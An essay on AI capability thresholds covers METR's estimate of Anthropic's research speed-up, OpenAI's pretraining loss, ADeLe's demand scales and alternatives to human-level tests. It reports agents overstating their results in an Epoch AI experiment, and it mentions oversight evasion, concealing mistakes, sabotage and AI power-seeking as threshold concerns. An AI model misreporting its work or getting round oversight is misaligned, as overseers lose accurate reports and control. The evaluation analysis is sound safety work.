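The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work.

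METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If progress did speed up to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

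*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts still running in 2026, offers a plausible rival explanation. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models, only later.

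METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that is true. OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows that a company can double its rate of progress and sustain it without AI doing much of the research. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore better established than its cause. Anthropic's threshold allows for this uncertainty, since it requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

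### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The acceleration is much larger in OpenAI's own data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample from the company's codebase. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

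If pretraining loss were the agreed measure of progress, OpenAI's pace would already meet the fivefold test, since loss had been falling seven times as fast for about nine months when OpenAI published the data. But OpenAI's test counts generations of models, and pretraining loss can't capture most of a step like the one from o1 to o3 because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

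Two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December that offers a possible explanation. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. A model could then be much better at predicting text without improving as much at finishing tasks.

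The test also requires a model to have caused the improvement, but human research could explain this one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers fixed the old problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then used computing power that was already available. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas the fast decline should continue if research by AI models is driving it. Another year of data would help a good deal in distinguishing the two explanations.

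### Agents that still fail at open-ended research

AI agents have performed much worse when tested directly as researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

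Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results.

Both studies are small. The Epoch AI test is also demanding because it compares the agents' work with a published success, which many human projects never produce. Still, the results are good evidence that these agents could not replace a research staff.

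The agents' failures in the two studies are weaker evidence against acceleration than against replacement. Suppose choosing questions and inventing methods takes up 10% of a researcher's time, and AI can do everything else almost instantly but cannot do that part. The agents would fail in both studies, yet the formula would still give a tenfold speed-up. The failures would matter more for acceleration if researchers already spent most of their time on ideas, or if checking the agents' overconfident reports took up the time the agents saved.

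Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is better evidence of progress towards replacing researchers than of how much Claude speeds up research. The estimate concerns who led the work, so using 26% as f, which would give a speed-up of at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, could be misleading. Claude may do nearly all of the coding in a project that a researcher leads, and a project that Claude leads under supervision may go no faster than before. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and six months of data are not much to base such a forecast on.

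### What the companies have concluded

Anthropic's judgments changed quickly over 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied too much on its models' inability to replace its researchers and had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

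Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) took acceleration more seriously, concluding that AI had made internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, still rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic's reasons were that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. By the autumn, only the first reason, which concerns replacement rather than acceleration, was still secure.

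On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who was not involved in METR's assessment, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had met the doubling test.

Anthropic agreed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its planned sale of shares. In an earlier filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment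 was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since a company's rate of progress can double without any single model being able to do a researcher's whole job.

If the July models had already doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late, a period equivalent to almost eight months at the earlier pace. That is a real delay, but a threshold based only on full substitution for human researchers would still not apply today. The rate test detected an acceleration that the comparison with human researchers would have missed, even though nobody can measure the rate very precisely.

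When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic's policy commits the company to much less than it recommends for the industry as a whole. Its plans for this level include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using other AI systems to search the logs for problems, and having at least one outside expert review its risk reports. Its industry-wide recommendations say developers should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and their own chief executives couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations unless its competitors do too.

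OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below even its High threshold for self-improvement, which implies that Astra was worth less than giving each researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is far less than the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers at Anthropic. Astra may have been much less useful to OpenAI's researchers than Claude was to Anthropic's, or OpenAI's tests may have missed benefits that would show up in the company's actual rate of progress. An outside study like METR's would help to show which explanation is right.

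## Thresholds that do not depend on human level

Tests of the rate of progress suit only AI research, but developers can write other thresholds that do not depend on whether a model is as good as a person. They can work out which capabilities a harm requires, rate tasks on fixed scales of difficulty, measure how fast a model learns, or replace one general threshold with several specific ones.

### Working back from the harm

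Google defines each critical level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and tests how close its models are to that level. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to identify models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

Suppose the critical score on a test is 80, models gain 5 points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every four months. An alert at 60 is low enough, because a model that scores 59 at one assessment will reach only 79 by the next. If the alert were at 70, a model could score 69 at one assessment without setting it off and reach 89 by the next.

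A minimal set contains only what the harm requires, but one harm can have several minimal sets. An attacker might get into a company's network by finding and exploiting a software flaw, or by researching an employee and persuading them to reveal a password. An evaluator who considered only the first route would set a trigger that came too late for a model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at impersonating people.

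Listing the skills by asking experts how they would do the job can bring human bias back in. Chess programs overtook the best players by searching far more positions, although their intuition for the game was probably still worse. Go programs that could beat top professionals had a weakness that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. A list of the skills needed for professional Go would probably have included the one these programs lacked. In AI research, people need good judgment about which experiments to run, but a system that can easily run a thousand experiments may need less of it. Evaluators should therefore ask whether speed, extra copies or trial and error could replace each skill on the list.

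Outsiders can't easily check Google's sets of capabilities. Its published threshold for weapons describes the help a model gives and the harm that would result, but doesn't list the capabilities involved. The stealth threshold is more specific and lists the ability to discover and use details of the model's own deployment, and the ability to get round basic oversight. Because these two are published, anyone can argue about whether they are the right ones. Google has an obvious reason to be less open about weapons, since a precise list of what an attacker needs would help attackers.

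### Rating tasks on eighteen scales

ADeLe measures tasks and models on the same scales, so evaluators can compare what a task demands with what a model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) provides a rubric for each of 18 demands that a written question can make. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three examples per level.

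| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences, such as mathematics and computing; applied sciences and professions; everyday life |
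| Features of the task (2) | Atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before; volume, or how long the task takes a competent person |

The last two scales cover things that make a task harder without requiring more skill. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, though the arithmetic is the same.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good, but outside auditors might interpret the rubrics differently.

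To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions could push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also would not change if other companies released better models, although a percentile or a factor score might.

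A full profile covers 18 abilities and can help explain why a model fails a task. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is well above what the task demands.

Profiles are less reliable for strong models because the set has few level-5 questions and the fitting method assumes that every model fails completely at level 20. This assumption gets half of the total weight, so it considerably affects any ability above 5, which some models in the study already had. The most capable model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is far behind current models. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+.

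### How well the scales predict success

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model for each AI system to predict whether the system would answer a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the system got right received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, and compared the results.

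| What the method had to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it had seen | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The last row matters most for safety, because a new dangerous task will probably differ from the benchmarks used for training. In that row, the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but the score for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Like o1 and unlike GPT-4o, newer models reason at length before answering. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is different from the percentage of predictions that were right.

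These results come from a predictor trained on each system's past answers. A simpler formula that only compared the ability profile with a question's demands scored between 0.74 and 0.76, depending on the version. The profile alone is therefore useful but not precise enough to clear a model for release.

Microsoft suggests using ADeLe in policymaking and security auditing, but it would need much more work first. None of the 20 benchmarks tests a dangerous capability directly, and the selection rules excluded tasks with long answers or several valid solutions, which leaves out most realistic attacks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* invites other researchers to add benchmarks, levels and dimensions, so biosecurity specialists could write scales for laboratory work. In the meantime, evaluators could apply the existing rubrics to their own tests. Zhou and colleagues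 found that a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. The same analysis might show that a test of laboratory troubleshooting mostly measures recall.

A profile also leaves out what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's demand levels to help predict failures, but also argues for measuring propensities, which make behaviours such as concealing a mistake more likely. Two models with identical profiles could differ greatly in how likely they are to sabotage their developer's work. Google considers propensities when it decides whether a model that has crossed its stealth threshold is acceptably safe.

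### The people inside the scales

ADeLe doesn't rank models against people, but human comparisons determine what its levels mean. Zhou and colleagues based the knowledge levels on stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. They then chose a common rule for all the scales. A question belongs at level L if random groups of 10ᴸ people would include someone who could answer it at least 95% of the time. For level 4, the share p of people who can answer has to satisfy

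1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.95

so p is about 0.0003, or 3 people in 10,000. This was only a rule of thumb, and Romero and colleagues later found that the true ratio between levels varies widely from scale to scale.

The volume scale also measures human working time. Level 4 runs from 100 to 1,000 minutes, and level 5+ covers anything longer. The ADeLe Team describes METR's time horizon, published a few weeks after ADeLe, as a very similar idea.

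This use of humans as a reference does less harm than most. Romero and colleagues compare it to horsepower, a unit that James Watt based on horses but that can also describe a mill or a light bulb. An engine can exceed the power of one horse, and ADeLe's levels likewise extend beyond an average or expert person. A model can score 5 on one scale and 2 on another without anyone having to decide whether it is human-level overall. The human reference still influences which abilities have scales, because the list draws mainly on human psychology, along with research on animals and machines.

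### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues think testing individual skills is hopeless because there is no end to them. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new ones. They don't provide a test, but an evaluator could choose tasks the system has never seen, set a pass mark, and record how much practice the system needs to reach it.

The result would depend on how the evaluator measured practice. If one system needs 10 examples and an hour of computing, while another needs 1,000 examples and one minute, the first learns faster per example but slower in computing time. Prior knowledge also affects the result, since a model trained on a lot of chemistry will pick up a new chemical procedure faster than an equally good learner that wasn't.

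Learning speed in general is a poor threshold for danger. A model that already knows how to carry out an attack doesn't need to learn anything, and a slow learner with that knowledge is still dangerous. A narrower version would be more useful. Let C be the lowest cost of getting a model to pass a test of some dangerous capability, including any extra training, and let B be the budget of the attacker in the threat model. The threshold is met when

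C ≤ B

This would catch a model that fails the test today but that anyone with a copy could train to pass it for $2,000. It matters most for models whose developers publish the weights, because outsiders can train them further. C is hard to estimate, because evaluators would have to try to teach the model the dangerous skill, or a harmless equivalent, and an attacker might find a cheaper method they missed.

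The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, also depends on human performance, because it requires a system that can learn to exceed people at every task people can do. They accept human performance as a useful reference in early development, but think that relying on it later would limit tests to human tasks.

### Several named thresholds instead of one

People often treat the arrival of human-level AI as a single turning point, but it stands in for several events that may happen at different times. AI might become able to:

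- speed up AI research enough for the gains to compound
- speed up other research, such as biotechnology
- seize power from people
- develop goals of its own and act on them
- transform the economy
- have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration

AI doesn't seem to need to match people at everything to transform the economy, deserve moral consideration or attempt to seize power. AI that automated only 80% of jobs would still transform the economy. Most people think that animals deserve some moral consideration, although animals fall far short of people at most intellectual tasks. An attempt to seize power might depend less on reasoning than on keeping memories between sessions, which ordinary software can provide. An AI's lack of an ability is therefore reassuring only if the danger in question requires that ability.

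Human-level ability may not be sufficient either, since a system exactly as good as one researcher, and no cheaper or faster, would add no more to AI research than another employee would.

Company frameworks already use separate thresholds, which cover AI research and loss of human control in some form. The frameworks have no thresholds for economic change or moral status, which raise different questions from the severe harms they address.

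The main weakness of a list of specific thresholds is that it can be incomplete. A general threshold can guard against dangers nobody has thought of, provided that they tend to emerge as general ability increases. More thresholds also mean more chances for error. If each of six independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A false alarm on one specific threshold should be less disruptive, though, because the company can respond with safeguards for that danger alone.

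"Human-level AI" is also convenient shorthand, since it lets people talk about advanced AI without listing six conditions. Using the phrase in conversation does little harm as long as no safeguards depend on it.

### Rewriting the research engineer threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement can be simplified to "equivalent to a mid-career research engineer". This wording can miss models that it should catch, such as one that greatly speeds up research but manages long projects badly.

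To rewrite it in ADeLe's terms, an evaluator would collect typical tasks from the job and rate them with the rubrics. The levels below are illustrative.

| Scale | Level | Example from the job |
|---|---|---|
| Formal sciences | 4 | Using university-level mathematics and computing |
| Critical thinking | 4 | Designing a fair comparison of two training methods |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | Finding the cause of a failed training run in long, partly contradictory records |
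| Learning and abstraction | 4 | Forming and testing hypotheses about an unfamiliar system |
| Knowing what one knows | 4 | Judging which conclusions a flawed data set can support |
| Atypicality | 4 | Solving problems in private code that differ from standard exercises |
| Volume | 5+ | Completing projects that take a person more than about 16 hours |

The threshold could then require a model to reach all seven levels. But an ability of 4 means a 50% chance of success at level 4 when none of the task's other demands is higher. If each of the seven demands caused failures independently, a model that barely met every requirement would complete 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, of tasks that combined them all. Zhou and colleagues found that taking the geometric mean of the separate chances worked reasonably well, and under that rule the model would complete half of these tasks.

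It would be safer to use the levels to select tasks and then test the model on them. The threshold might read: "The model completes at least half of 100 new tasks that independent raters place at or above all seven levels." One outside evaluator could choose the tasks, and another could check the ratings. A score of 50 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which the company could reduce by adding tasks. The threshold also wouldn't rise as engineers got better AI tools, because the volume rubric assumes a person working without them.

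The rewriting also makes failures more informative. Suppose a model does well on tasks that require every ability in the table except knowing what one knows, but fails most tasks that also require that ability. AI research could probably still speed up if human researchers checked the model's conclusions, so the company should drop the requirement. Keeping it would make the threshold trigger too late, as the original wording did. The scales make a threshold more precise, but the company still has to base its choice of requirements on a threat model rather than a job description.

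A threshold restated in demand levels would omit some of what the original wording covers. OpenAI's full threshold concerns how much researchers gain from the model, which demand levels don't measure. A model could pass all the tasks but be too expensive to use, or it could fail some and still double the staff's output by handling easier work. ADeLe also doesn't test whether a model can learn a company's code over months or know which colleague to ask, as engineers do. And because the top volume category has no upper limit, a two-day project and a two-month project are both rated 5+.

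### The case for keeping human yardsticks

Misuse risk depends on what a model adds to what people can already do. A model that can answer level-5 biology questions might greatly help a lone novice but not help a government laboratory at all if it already employs people who can answer them. A score for the model alone cannot show this difference, so even Google's misuse thresholds, which it derives from threats, need a baseline of what people could do without generative AI.

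Human comparisons also connect a threshold to past experience. Threat analysts have records of what people with a given training have attempted, how often they failed and what stopped them. Nobody has comparable records for a system with a critical-thinking score of 4.6. Evaluators could eventually link such scores to real incidents, but a company deciding about a model this month needs evidence that already exists.

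Officials can understand and challenge a comparison with humans more easily than a threshold that doesn't refer to humans. Romero and colleagues give this as a reason to keep humans as a reference, since policymakers and the public have intuitions about what people can and can't do. A legislator who hears that a model lets a novice do a virologist's work knows roughly why that matters and which expert to call. The ADeLe Team considers its own use of test results more robust than the OECD's AI scales, on which experts assign levels to models without running a battery of tests, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler, especially for policymakers. Ordinary people can also catch some false claims about human equivalence. For example, employees will notice if their company says its model can't do an engineer's job while replacing its engineers with that model.

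Human comparisons are easy for officials to understand, but officials can still draw the wrong conclusions from them. The phrase "better than most virologists on a written test" led many people to expect AI to help novices more than the 2025 laboratory trial found it did. Officials would probably do best with a human comparison that describes the practical result, backed by technical scores for people who want to check it.

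The most serious worry about new scales is that the companies they bind could adjust them. Suppose a model answers 80% of level-3 questions and 50% of level-4 questions. The model is at level 4 if the company defines ability as a 50% success rate, but at level 3 if it requires 80%. The company could also choose easier questions, a different rating model or a new version of the rubric, and few outsiders would understand the effect. Google already allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This can be sensible when an alert was set too low, but Google makes the judgment itself. A company cannot change a human baseline such as what novices were able to do in 2021.

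Companies can also adjust human comparisons by recruiting crowd workers instead of specialists or by interpreting "meaningful help" generously. A published rubric at least lets outsiders rate the same tasks again. The better protection for either kind of threshold is to fix the tasks, the pass mark and any human baseline before testing a model, and require an outside body's agreement to change them later.
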